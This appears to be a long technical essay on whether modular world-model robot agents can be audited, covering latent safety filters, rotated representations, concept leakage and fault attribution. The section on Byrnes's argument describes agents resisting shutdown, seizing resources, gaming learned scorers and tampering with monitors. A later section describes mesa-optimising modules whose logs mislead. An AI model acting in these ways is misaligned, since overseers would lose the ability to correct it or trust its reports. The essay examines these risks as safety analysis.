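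The researchers repaired the original system by also training the encoder to keep enough information for another network to work out which action had occurred between two images. This raised the success rate from 0.3% to 35%, while the cost remained the same kind of distance. A new cost was enough in You and colleagues' experiment, where the encoder already had the necessary information, but here engineers had to retrain the world model.

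### Written rules and latent inputs

A readable, correct safety rule can fail for the same reason. As the cup example showed, no weight on closeness can send the robot around the table if the encoder misses the person. A separate program that rejects plans with a closeness score above 5 would also fail, because it would use the same incorrectly low score.

A rule can also go wrong even when the representation contains every fact. Under the theorems about LeJEPA, a perfectly trained encoder can still rotate the true variables. Planning towards a goal works after the rotation, but a limit on one variable does not.

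Let z₁ be a robot's speed and z₂ the height of its gripper above or below its shoulder, both in convenient units. The designers want the speed to stay at or below 1, and they write the rule "first variable at most 1". Now suppose that the encoder has turned the two variables by 90°:

(z₁, z₂) → (−z₂, z₁)

The first variable is now −z₂, so the rule requires −z₂ ≤ 1, or z₂ ≥ −1. It limits how far the gripper can drop and places no limit on speed:

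| True speed | True gripper height | Encoder's output | Rule's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | (0, 3) | Allowed | Too fast |
| 0.5 | −2 | (2, 0.5) | Rejected | Safe |

Labelled data can repair this. Engineers record the robot's speed with an ordinary sensor while the encoder processes the camera images, then fit a linear probe that predicts speed from the representation. In this example the probe would find that speed is the second number, and the rule becomes "second number at most 1". More generally, if a rule in the true variables is w · z ≤ c and the encoder's output is h = Qz, the equivalent rule is

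(Qw) · h ≤ c

because rotating both lists leaves their product unchanged. A minimum distance from people takes more work, since engineers would have to fit probes for the positions of the robot and the person and calculate the distance from those.

The repaired rule is only as accurate as the probe. If the fitted direction is off by 10°, the rule in the true variables becomes roughly 0.98z₁ + 0.17z₂ ≤ 1. With the gripper at a height of −5, it would allow a speed of 1.9. That position might be rare in the labelled data, but planners tend to find errors in whatever they optimise. A planner optimising for time could go faster by lowering the gripper.

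Engineers would also have to repeat the fitting whenever they retrained the encoder. LeJEPA's training objective has the same value for every rotation of the embedding, so a new training run can produce a different rotation. Without refitting, the same code would then limit something else.

### Byrnes's argument about the intrinsic cost

Some rules are hard to write into a cost function, whatever variables it uses. In 2023, Steven Byrnes argued in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to make a very capable agent controllable or kind. LeCun's paper suggests terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, and others that reward the agent for human company and for joy in people nearby.

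Byrnes objects to the first group because they give an agent reasons to resist control. An agent that minimises the time its battery is low has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. He argues that leaving these terms out wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and many ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

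He imagines how engineers might build one of the social terms. People watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce the scores, freeze its weights, and put it in the intrinsic cost. The result would be fixed, as LeCun requires, but an auditor would find a neural network instead of a readable rule.

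That network would have to score situations unlike any that people had labelled, and the critic would have to score plans unlike any the agent had tried. Byrnes thinks both would make errors that the agent would find and exploit, because its planner searches for whatever gets the best score. For example, an agent could keep people on drugs that made them praise it, and the network might score them as happy. Or it could edit films of happy people until some odd texture produced an extreme score.

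The argument about power and self-preservation applies to agents far more capable than a warehouse robot, but the one about trained scores also applies to current systems, including any robot whose "closeness" score comes from a neural network.

A commenter replied that LeCun's intrinsic cost reads the outputs of the perception module and the world model, not raw video as Byrnes had assumed. The paper supports the commenter. Byrnes answered that the scoring network might then handle new situations better, but that labelling its examples could become much harder. If somebody is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label depends on which of those facts the representation contains, and the labellers can't read the representation. He also asked how a fixed cost module could keep working while learning changes the representations it reads. This is the rotation problem with variables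 that shift while the robot is in use.

The commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text, and letting the world model change very slowly, perhaps only between versions. V-JEPA 2-AC's developers did something similar when they froze the encoder before training the predictor. Freezing the encoder keeps the inputs to a rule stable, but also prevents the encoder from learning to represent a hazard it has missed.

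A longer reply argued that a modified version of the design might be made safe. It proposed a monitor to record how much of a plan's appeal came from the social terms and how much from terms for power or resources. If the balance was unusual for the situation, the agent would have to plan again. Such a monitor would be fairly easy to add because it could use the separate cost terms in the planner's log. The reply conceded that the monitor could fail, that the agent could tamper with it, and that the whole approach needed a lot of new science. It also suggested trained components that judge whether a plan respects ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes said he had no idea what code would match that description.

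### Safety filters that read latent representations

Researchers have tested a narrower kind of safety rule, the latent safety filter, on real and simulated robots. The filter uses the world model's representation to check each action before the robot takes it, and substitutes a safer action if it predicts a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that engineers train such filters on images labelled for visible hazards, using futures predicted by the world model. Errors in either the labels or the predictions can therefore make a filter wrong.

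Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the camera can't detect the hazard. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

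An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed this problem. A probe on the colour camera's representation predicted whether the wax was too hot with 87% accuracy, but most of the images were safe, so a probe could score well by nearly always predicting "safe". When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 98% for infrared.

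They then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reproduce the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary. The colour images still didn't reveal the temperature reliably, but the robot had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax.

In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour-only model could recognise a spill once it had happened, but it predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues corrected this without retraining, by setting the filter to stop the robot at a lower predicted chance of a spill. They used 50 recorded spills to choose the new threshold, which was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for a model that also had a touch sensor.

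After the change, both robots spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with the touch sensor poured in 60% of trials and the colour-only robot in 18%. Changing one readable number made the colour-only robot safer, but because it couldn't tell a full bottle from an empty one, it also stopped doing most of the harmless pouring.

The encoder can cause the same problem when the hazard is visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball moving through a maze with one block in its way, visible in the camera image. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

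They also proved that no filter can make up for an encoder that gives two such scenes the same representation. The filter computes its verdict from the representation and the proposed action, so it must give the same verdict on the same action in both scenes, and that verdict must be wrong for one of them. A better classifier or a more carefully written rule would not fix this.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filters. The first used the planner's ordinary representation. The second used a representation from a world model that they had also trained to predict danger. The third used its own small encoder, trained only on safety labels, alongside the unchanged world model.

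Each filter had the same target for missed hazards so that the comparison would be fair. A program scored 598 dangerous actions that the filter hadn't trained on, with higher scores meaning more danger, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A new dangerous action of the same kind then has less than a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

| Filter | Dangerous actions allowed | Dangerous actions allowed when the block was the hazard | Scene pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
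|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's representation | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one that read the planner's representation missed 15.3% of the collisions caused by the block. It met the overall target because most hazards were walls, and it could use the ball's measured position to avoid those. An auditor who checked only the overall rate would have approved a robot that couldn't detect the block, so the audit needs a separate rate for each kind of hazard.

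The separate encoder is a good argument for modular design. Engineers added it without changing the planner or the world model, and the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The share of runs ending in contact with a wall fell from 37% with no filter to 6% with the separate encoder, and the share ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. But the filter relied on a trained classifier with 20 numbers as input, 16 of them learned, so the auditor could see that the filter had rejected an action but not that a block was the reason.

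These results come from one simulated maze. The 2% limit also applies to random actions like those in the test data, and a planner's actions may differ. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that rewards and safety can require a representation to contain different information. It adds that a robot's memory of an object can become out of date if the world changes while the robot isn't looking. The evidence it reviews on outdated memories comes from experiments with models and doesn't establish that these memories have caused harm in deployed systems.

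### Changing a constraint or goal while the robot is in use

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of danger. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built one that takes its constraint from an image. The user supplies an image of something the robot must avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table, and the filter keeps the robot from producing a similar scene. The user can change the constraint without retraining by supplying a different image.

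This worked better after the researchers taught the system what "similar" should mean. They trained a small extra network, called a projector, on pairs of images labelled with how far apart the objects were. In a simulated driving task, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with 76% accuracy without the projector and 94% with it, where accuracy on safe and unsafe states counted equally. Starting from positions where a crash was avoidable, the car stayed safe in 84% of runs without the projector and 92% with it.

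The filter also has a threshold for how similar a scene can be to the forbidden one. The researchers set it using labelled examples, with forbidden zones of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres plus a small margin. The car's closest approach then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. Engineers could therefore adjust the safety distance quite precisely by changing only the threshold, because labelled examples had tied it to distances in metres.

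When a real robot arm swept objects across a table, the filter kept them out of the forbidden zone nearly all the time. The method is limited to constraints that resemble images from the world model's training. A picture can also be ambiguous, since a photograph of sweets beside a laptop could forbid sweets in that place or sweets near any laptop. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on positions, so their robot would apply the first meaning, but an auditor could find this out only by checking the training labels or testing the robot.

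Strohm and colleagues let users change the goal with a sentence. After repairing the encoder, they trained a small network to turn a sentence such as "The red object is at the green zone" into a goal representation, and left the world model unchanged. When the disc only had to move to a coloured zone, the system succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 100% when the planner received a picture of the goal.

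The researchers checked that the sentence controlled the choice by swapping the named zone with one of another colour, so that the wrong zone was where the target would normally be. In all 300 attempts, the disc finished closer to the zone named in the sentence. An auditor could use the same test on any system that takes instructions in words.

Pushing an object to a zone was much harder. On the two middle levels of difficulty, the robot succeeded in 4% of attempts when the task was described in a single sentence. Dividing the task into three sentences, such as first getting behind the object and then pushing it halfway, raised the success rate to 25%. When the researchers reworded the three sentences with nouns that the network hadn't trained on, success fell to 9% on one level and 6% on the other. The new instructions meant the same thing to a person, so an auditor could not have told from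 reading them that the robot was about to fail.

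## Do modules keep to their assigned jobs?

Auditors can use a planner's log to explain an action only if each module does the job its name suggests. A system has structural modularity if it divides into parts with many connections inside each part and few between them. It has functional modularity if each part also does a distinct job. A system built to LeCun's six-module diagram has structural modularity, but whether it has functional modularity depends on how engineers train it.

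Training several modules together can pull them away from their assigned jobs. When gradients pass from one module to another, a fault in one can produce a compensating change in the other. The robot with the coffee cup brushed past a person because, with the weight on closeness at 0.2, plan A cost 4.2 and plan B, the detour, cost 5.2. Suppose the engineers leave the weight alone and train the world model until the robot takes the routes that people prefer. Tripling every closeness score would achieve this. Plan A would cost 3 + 0.2 × 18 = 6.6 and plan B would cost 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6, so the robot would take the detour.

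The robot now behaves well, but its log contains false closeness scores, and they interfere with later corrections. If an engineer raises the weight to 2, the detour's total cost should be 7, which is less than the 10 for waiting until the person leaves. With the tripled scores, the total is 11, so the robot waits.

### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how much separation modules need before they specialise. They built a network from two modules of 25 artificial neurons each and gave each module a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

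The researchers varied p, the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. They measured structural modularity with a standard score:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The measure of structural modularity is 0 when the network has every possible connection and approaches 0.5 when there are no connections between modules. Three tests measured functional modularity: how well a probe could recognise each digit from each module's activity, how much removing a module worsened recognition, and how closely each module's activity followed each digit.

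The modules were only weakly specialised even with Q above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At a Q of 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist (69 of 625 in each direction). *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the study with 100 neurons per module, found an even more extreme pattern, in which two of the three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, with about 1% of the connections between modules left.

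Modules specialised more when they were smaller and had fewer connections. They specialised less when both received both digits, or when the two digits tended to be the same. Specialisation also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information, so a module's job could change within a few steps.

The interfaces in world-model agents are much wider than one bit. Even LeWorldModel's carries 192 numbers. Several of LeCun's modules would also receive the same state estimate, and shared inputs weakened specialisation in the digit experiment. But Béna and Goodman trained their modules only on the final answer, whereas a JEPA's predictor has its own training target, which should help keep it to its assigned job. Béna and Goodman also caution that their networks were small and their tasks simple.

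Where the boundary between modules falls matters too. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how simple networks learn about eight objects, each in its own position, that are large or small, square or round, and red or blue. A network that uses only these three features can learn the correct response to all eight objects from as few as three suitable examples, but one that relies on position needs all eight. Undivided networks ended up using both features and position. Dividing the network solved this problem only when the division matched the data exactly, with one module for the features and another for the positions. A test with a larger network that labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999 supported the theory.

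Engineers who build a world-model agent face the same problem, and they don't know in advance how the work should be divided between modules. Whether something is "dangerously close", for example, is partly a fact about the scene, which belongs in the world model, and partly a judgement, which belongs in the cost module.

### Right answers from modules doing the wrong job

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct check of whether modules do the jobs they are named for. It studies neural module networks, which answer a question by running a short program whose steps are small trained networks. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, one module finds the dogs, another keeps only the black ones, and a third counts each group. The sentence is true if the counts match.

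The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, and in the basic version they trained the modules only on whether the final answer was right. For 536 examples, experts then marked the objects that each module should have selected. The module score below combines missed objects and false detections. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the system could choose only from boxes that an object detector had proposed.

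| System | Correct answers | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a restricted counter, separate word inputs and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The modular system with the most correct answers had the worst module score. Its flexible counter received visual information about the objects as well as the earlier modules' selections, so it could learn to find some of the objects itself. As a result, training did little to make the earlier modules select the right objects.

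Earlier modules also took over the jobs of later ones. The input for "dogs" could contain traces of the word "black" from the same sentence, so the module for finding dogs could learn to find only black dogs, leaving the next module with nothing to do. The best version removed those traces, used a counter that received no visual information, and trained the finding and filtering modules on labelled objects. Its module score was four times that of the flexible version, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

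In a related test on written passages, Subramanian and colleagues let the system skip the program and use a module that went straight to the answer. This raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 out of 100, but the other modules' outputs became less accurate, and their error score rose from 6.9 to 9.5. LeCun's policy network is also a shortcut. The risk that it will draw other modules away from their jobs is smaller if engineers train it only to copy the planner and don't let its gradients reach those modules.

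### Readable labels with hidden information

Readable labels on the interface don't necessarily solve the problem. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as the visible features of a skin lesion, then uses only those predictions to decide whether the lesion is malignant. A doctor can correct a concept and see whether the diagnosis changes.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies leakage, where such a list carries information beyond what its labels describe. For example, a model might output 0.91 for "irregular border" when a lesion is harmless and 0.97 when it is malignant. Both numbers count as "yes", so the concept is correct both times, but the second stage can use the exact value to predict the diagnosis.

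The researchers measure leakage between a concept and the final answer as

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the correct answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much learning the concept reduces that uncertainty. A positive score means the predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the true value does.

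Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted both the concepts and the final answers with perfect accuracy. When they replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, one model did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts from the start. The other did 67 percentage points worse because its second stage had been relying on the decimals in the predicted values. An auditor who checked only whether the predicted concepts were accurate would have passed both models.

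The two models differed in their training. When engineers train both stages together, they minimise

λ × concept error + answer error

and the model that failed had a λ of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Increasing λ reduced leakage in the experiments but didn't eliminate it. Leakage is impossible if engineers train the stages separately on the true concepts and allow only a yes or no for each concept to pass between them.

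*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage makes a model less interpretable when the list of concepts is incomplete. One of its models had 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. After people corrected several of its concepts, it was more accurate than a separately trained model with all of its concepts corrected. Corrections can therefore still be useful in a model that carries extra information, but an auditor would still have to account for the 500 unlabelled numbers.

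The same could happen in a world-model agent with a human-readable output for distance. If engineers trained that output together with the cost module, it might be accurate to the nearest half-metre and still carry other information in its decimals.

### When the critic's job moves into the encoder

Destrade and colleagues trained an encoder to make distance in its representation reflect travel time, so the encoder does part of the critic's job. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be a few centimetres apart in the room but far apart in such a representation. This helps the planner, but an auditor would be wrong to read distances in the representation as physical distances.

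The paper also compared training the encoder on the value objective first and the predictor afterwards with training everything together. With the best-performing version of the distance, separate training succeeded in 71% of attempts on a wall task with small steps, against 61% for joint training. With larger steps the figures were 96% and 85%, and in mazes they were 63% and 43%. Separate training can therefore improve performance, but here it didn't give the encoder a neutral job, because the encoder had learned only from the value objective.

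### Joint training in LeWAM

*LeWAM*, published in October 2026, reports large gains from the opposite approach. Its training minimises

prediction error + action error + λR

where R is the penalty against collapse. The action error measures how well a policy reproduces recorded actions, given the state and the goal. Gradients from both errors reach the shared encoder. To plan, the system draws several action sequences from the policy and adjusts each one by gradient descent, so that its predicted result gets closer to the goal.

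The jointly trained system had an average success rate of 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel. For goals 100 steps away, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. Planning was 32.3 times as fast, at 52.5 plans per second instead of 1.62. The two systems also differed in the source of the candidate plans and the search method, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint training. A narrower test kept the policy and the search but used a frozen image encoder pretrained by other researchers. Planning then succeeded 82.7% of the time across four tasks, compared with 91.5% with the jointly trained encoder.

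An auditor would learn less about why the robot acted from LeWAM's log than from LeWorldModel's. LeWorldModel's planner draws 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, mostly without regard to what people or robots usually do. LeWAM's candidates all start from the policy, and a small penalty discourages large changes to them. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, drawing more than eight candidates did not consistently help. LeWAM's log could correctly show that the chosen plan had the lowest predicted cost but omit the more important fact that the policy had proposed only similar plans.

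Without search, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, less than five percentage points below the full planner. On a task with a cube, both succeeded every time. Much of the decision therefore happens in the policy network, where an auditor has no list of predicted outcomes to read.

Joint training also changed what probes could read from the representation. The table compares R² for LeWorldModel and LeWAM.

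| Task | Objects, LeWorldModel | Objects, LeWAM | Robot's own position, LeWorldModel | Robot's own position, LeWAM | Recorded next action, LeWorldModel | Recorded next action, LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Moving a cube | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Scene with drawer and window | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
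| Button puzzle | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The robot's position became easier to read from LeWAM's state estimate on all four tasks, but the state of the objects became much harder to read in the puzzle. The estimate also contained more information about what the robot would probably do next. This may be partly because it records the robot's position better, and an arm's position often suggests its next movement. Even so, an auditor can't assume that the estimate describes only the scene.

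LeWAM's world model still worked for planning when the researchers removed the policy and used the cross-entropy method to choose actions. LeWAM succeeded in 86% of attempts on the cube task, compared with 63.8% for LeWorldModel, but in only 84% on the block task, compared with 92.4%. However, the policy and the world model share weights beyond the encoder, because the part of the network that produces actions also processes candidate actions for the world model. Retraining the policy to remove an unwanted behavior could therefore change the world model's predictions as well.

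Hegde, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA published a different model, also called LeWAM, in the same month. Their paper, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), found that joint training made the state easier to read. On the block task, a linear probe's R² for the robot and the block rose from 0.54 to 0.81, and it rose on three other tasks too. Blurring the boundary between modules can therefore help an auditor read the state, even if it makes the action harder to explain. However, neither this LeWAM nor the researchers' version of LeWorldModel kept readable information about the moving distractions they had added to the images.

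Hegde and colleagues give another reason to put a policy inside the planner. With only about 200 human demonstrations per task, a planner that searched freely over actions exploited errors in the world model and chose plans that failed. Searching only among actions the policy could produce worked better.

Developers who compete on success rates and speed therefore have an incentive to combine the modules, and those measures don't show how much harder the combined system is to audit. Many already combine them. *VT-WAM* (2026) names six recent systems that learn to predict the future and choose actions under a shared objective, and contrasts them with older systems that predict first and then work out the actions.

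### Copied plans and changing settings

Even if engineers keep the planner separate, they may not use it for every action. In LeCun's design, a policy network would be trained, by a method called distillation, to copy the planner's choices but not the predictions and costs behind them.

Suppose the coffee robot's planner always went left because the table was on the right. A policy network could copy all of those choices by learning to go left. If somebody then moved the table, the planner would compare the routes again, but the policy network might still go left. The planner's old logs would explain the choices made in training well, but they would give the wrong reason for the policy network going left after the table moved.

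An auditor could rerun the planner on the stored state and compare its choice with the policy network's. The robot could do this for nearly every action if its planner were as fast as LeWAM's, which takes about 20 milliseconds per plan. With a planner as slow as V-JEPA 2-AC's, the auditor would have to check a sample of actions afterwards. A mismatch would reveal a problem, but even if the choices matched, the policy network might have based its choice on different factors.

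The configurator is harder to audit because it adjusts all the other modules. An auditor who tests the cost module with one group of settings learns little about how the module behaves with another. Even if the configurator controlled only 20 on-off settings, an auditor would have 1,048,576 combinations to test.

The settings can also hide where a decision came from. Suppose the configurator lowers the weight on closeness from 1 to 0.2 when the robot is late. The log would show that the planner correctly minimised the cost, but it was the configurator, a trained network with no list of alternatives, that decided to accept a close pass. Recording every setting would at least reveal such a change. Limiting the values the configurator can choose would also help, but no experiment yet shows how much flexibility the system would lose.

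### Freezing and separate training

Freezing a module stops later training from changing it. If engineers had frozen the coffee robot's world model, training on people's preferred routes could not have tripled its closeness scores. They would have had to change the cost module, where the fault was. V-JEPA 2-AC has part of this protection because its encoder is frozen.

Freezing the encoder may reduce performance only slightly. *LeWAM* includes a test on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks. The jointly trained version succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts, and a version with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded in 32. The robot used the policy directly, without planning, so this small test doesn't show how freezing would affect a planner. In the simulated planning tests, the version with the frozen encoder did about nine points worse.

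Freezing the encoder stops it from adapting to the critic, but the critic can still use anything in the encoder's output. Yes-or-no concepts prevented this in the bottleneck models, but a robot arm can't work from a short list of yes-or-no facts. Engineers can instead penalise overlap in the information that modules hold during training. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks had to remember two independent streams of information. Their neurons mixed the two streams unless training penalised the information that two groups of neurons shared.

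### Hidden optimisers

More seriously, a module might learn to plan for itself. AI safety researchers call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. If a world model became one, it might produce predictions that steer the robot's actions toward that objective. The planner's log would then be misleading even though every calculation in it was correct.

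Some early readers of LeCun's paper argued that his design made modules other than the planner less likely to learn to plan. Gradient descent tends to produce internal search when search helps a network do its task. If the system already has a planner, the other modules have less need to learn one. Other readers replied that every module has to optimise something to do its job well. To estimate the cost of the next hundred steps, for example, the critic has to estimate what the agent will do in them, and some internal planning might improve the estimate.

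Whether a module keeps to its job depends largely on whether training rewards it for its effect on the agent's behaviour. A world model that learns from recordings can't change the next observation, so the best it can do is predict it accurately. If engineers instead train the model on whether the robot succeeds, a false prediction can reduce the training error by leading to a better action, as the tripled closeness scores did. LeWAM learns from recorded observations and actions, so its training doesn't create this incentive, despite its shared encoder. This reasoning supports the more optimistic view of world models trained only to predict, but no experiment has yet tested that view in an agent like LeCun's.

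### Modules that nobody designed

End-to-end models can also develop separate functions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers and looked for the weights needed for each sum. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, had learned addition separately for each pair. When they removed the weights for the first sum, accuracy on it fell to 2%, but accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. An auditor who corrected a mistake in one copy would have to look for the same mistake in the other.

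More recent work finds separate functions even where no neuron has a single job. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tests for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of a network's activity damages task A but not task B, and removing another part does the reverse. In one type of recurrent network, dividing up the neurons produced no double dissociation, with a separation index of 0.00. Rotating the activity first, as one might rotate the mixed variables of a JEPA, raised the index to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47.

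They found similar divisions between content and style in vision models, and between grammar and meaning in language models. The evidence for these was weaker, because they tested which images or sentences the separated activity grouped together and didn't remove anything. In every case, the researchers had to decide which two functions to look for and supply examples of them, whereas an auditor of a system with designed modules at least knows where to start.

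A network can also learn to plan without a separate search procedure, as the Sokoban network described earlier did. An auditor therefore can't assume that an end-to-end model without a planning module has no plans. Training LeCun's policy network to copy long plans might also lead it to form plans of its own, which the planner's log wouldn't record.

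## When the whole system fails, can the fault be traced to one module?

An auditor can check whether a module is at fault by replacing its output with the correct answer, rerunning the system and seeing whether the failure goes away. For the robot that drove into a glass door, this means adding the door to the state estimate and running the world model, cost module and planner again. If the robot stops, the encoder was probably at fault. This test works well when one module is badly wrong and the others are right, but it can mislead when several small errors add up or when one module has adapted to another's mistakes.

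### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Suppose the coffee robot leaves a margin of 0.8 metres when it passes a person. The state estimate places the person 0.3 metres too far away, the world model predicts a step that is 0.3 metres too short, and the wheels drift 0.3 metres from the planned path. The errors add up to 0.9 metres, and the robot touches the person. Correcting any one of them leaves 0.6 metres, which is within the margin, so each of the three components counts as the cause under the replacement test.

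With a margin of 0.5 metres, the same test identifies none of them as the cause. Correcting any one error still leaves 0.6 metres of error, enough for a collision, although correcting any two would prevent it. An engineer who tried the repairs one at a time would conclude that none of them helped.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modular driving systems as prone to compounding errors and to losing information between modules.

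Errors in different modules can also cancel out. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 4.5 metres to stop, and its distance readings are 20% too low, so an obstacle 5 metres away gives a reading of 4. The engineers tuning the braking module found that the robot stopped in time if it braked at a reading of 4 metres, so they set it to brake there. If another team later corrects the distance readings, the robot will brake 4 metres from the obstacle and hit it.

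| Distance readings | Robot brakes at a reading of | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 4 m | 5 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| Correct | 4 m | 4 m | Hits the obstacle |
| 20% too low | 5 m | 6.25 m | Stops 1.75 m short |
| Correct | 5 m | 5 m | Stops 0.5 m short |

The better distance module causes a crash. An auditor who looked for the most recent change would find the distance module, which now works correctly. The remaining fault is in the braking threshold, which nobody had changed and which had worked only while the distance readings were wrong.

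### Correcting a captioning system by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) ran the replacement test on a system that captions photographs using three trained components. A visual detector lists what is in the photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model, which never receives the photograph, turns the listed words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

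Building a better version of each component would have taken months, so the researchers paid people online to simulate the improvements by correcting each component's output. Workers looked at the photograph and added or removed words in the detector's output. They marked the language model's captions that were badly written or described something implausible, and the researchers deleted these. They also chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each correction, the rest of the system ran as usual, and other workers rated the final caption from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a caption as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5.

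| Correction | Satisfactory captions, out of 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model, all corrections | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. But only 80.8% of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the reranker's top ten, so even a perfect choice from those ten would fail on the rest unless an earlier component improved too.

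Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop was seven captions in 1,000 and could be chance, but individual photographs show how a correction can do harm. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer beside a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer, the language model produced a caption about a person instead, because it rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely.

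Another caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model had used the word in an odd sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence over better ones. All three components contributed to the error, and Nushi and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell how much of it each had caused.

The whole test cost only $1,850, and it changed the designers' priorities. But it measured the effect of near-perfect corrections, and engineers can usually make only partial ones.

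### Entangled modules

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers describe the general problem from experience. They call it entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In ordinary software, a programmer can specify what a module should do and replace it with any other module that meets the specification. Engineers use machine learning when they can't write such a specification, so other modules come to depend on whatever the trained one happens to do.

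One of their examples is a module trained on badly calibrated input, like the robot's braking module. Another is a correction cascade, in which engineers train a second model to adjust the output of the first, then a third to adjust the second. Eventually any improvement to an early model makes the final output worse, so engineers can't improve the system. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of each input until engineers have checked the new version with every module that uses it. Each copy requires storage and maintenance, and it goes out of date.

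Retraining the later modules would fix the warehouse robot, because the braking module could learn the new threshold, but retraining doesn't always help. Suppose two detectors look for people in ten scenes, and only scenes 1 to 5 contain a person. Detector A misses the person in scenes 1, 2 and 3, and detector B in scenes 4 and 5. Neither gives false alarms, so a robot that stops when either detector responds acts correctly in all ten scenes.

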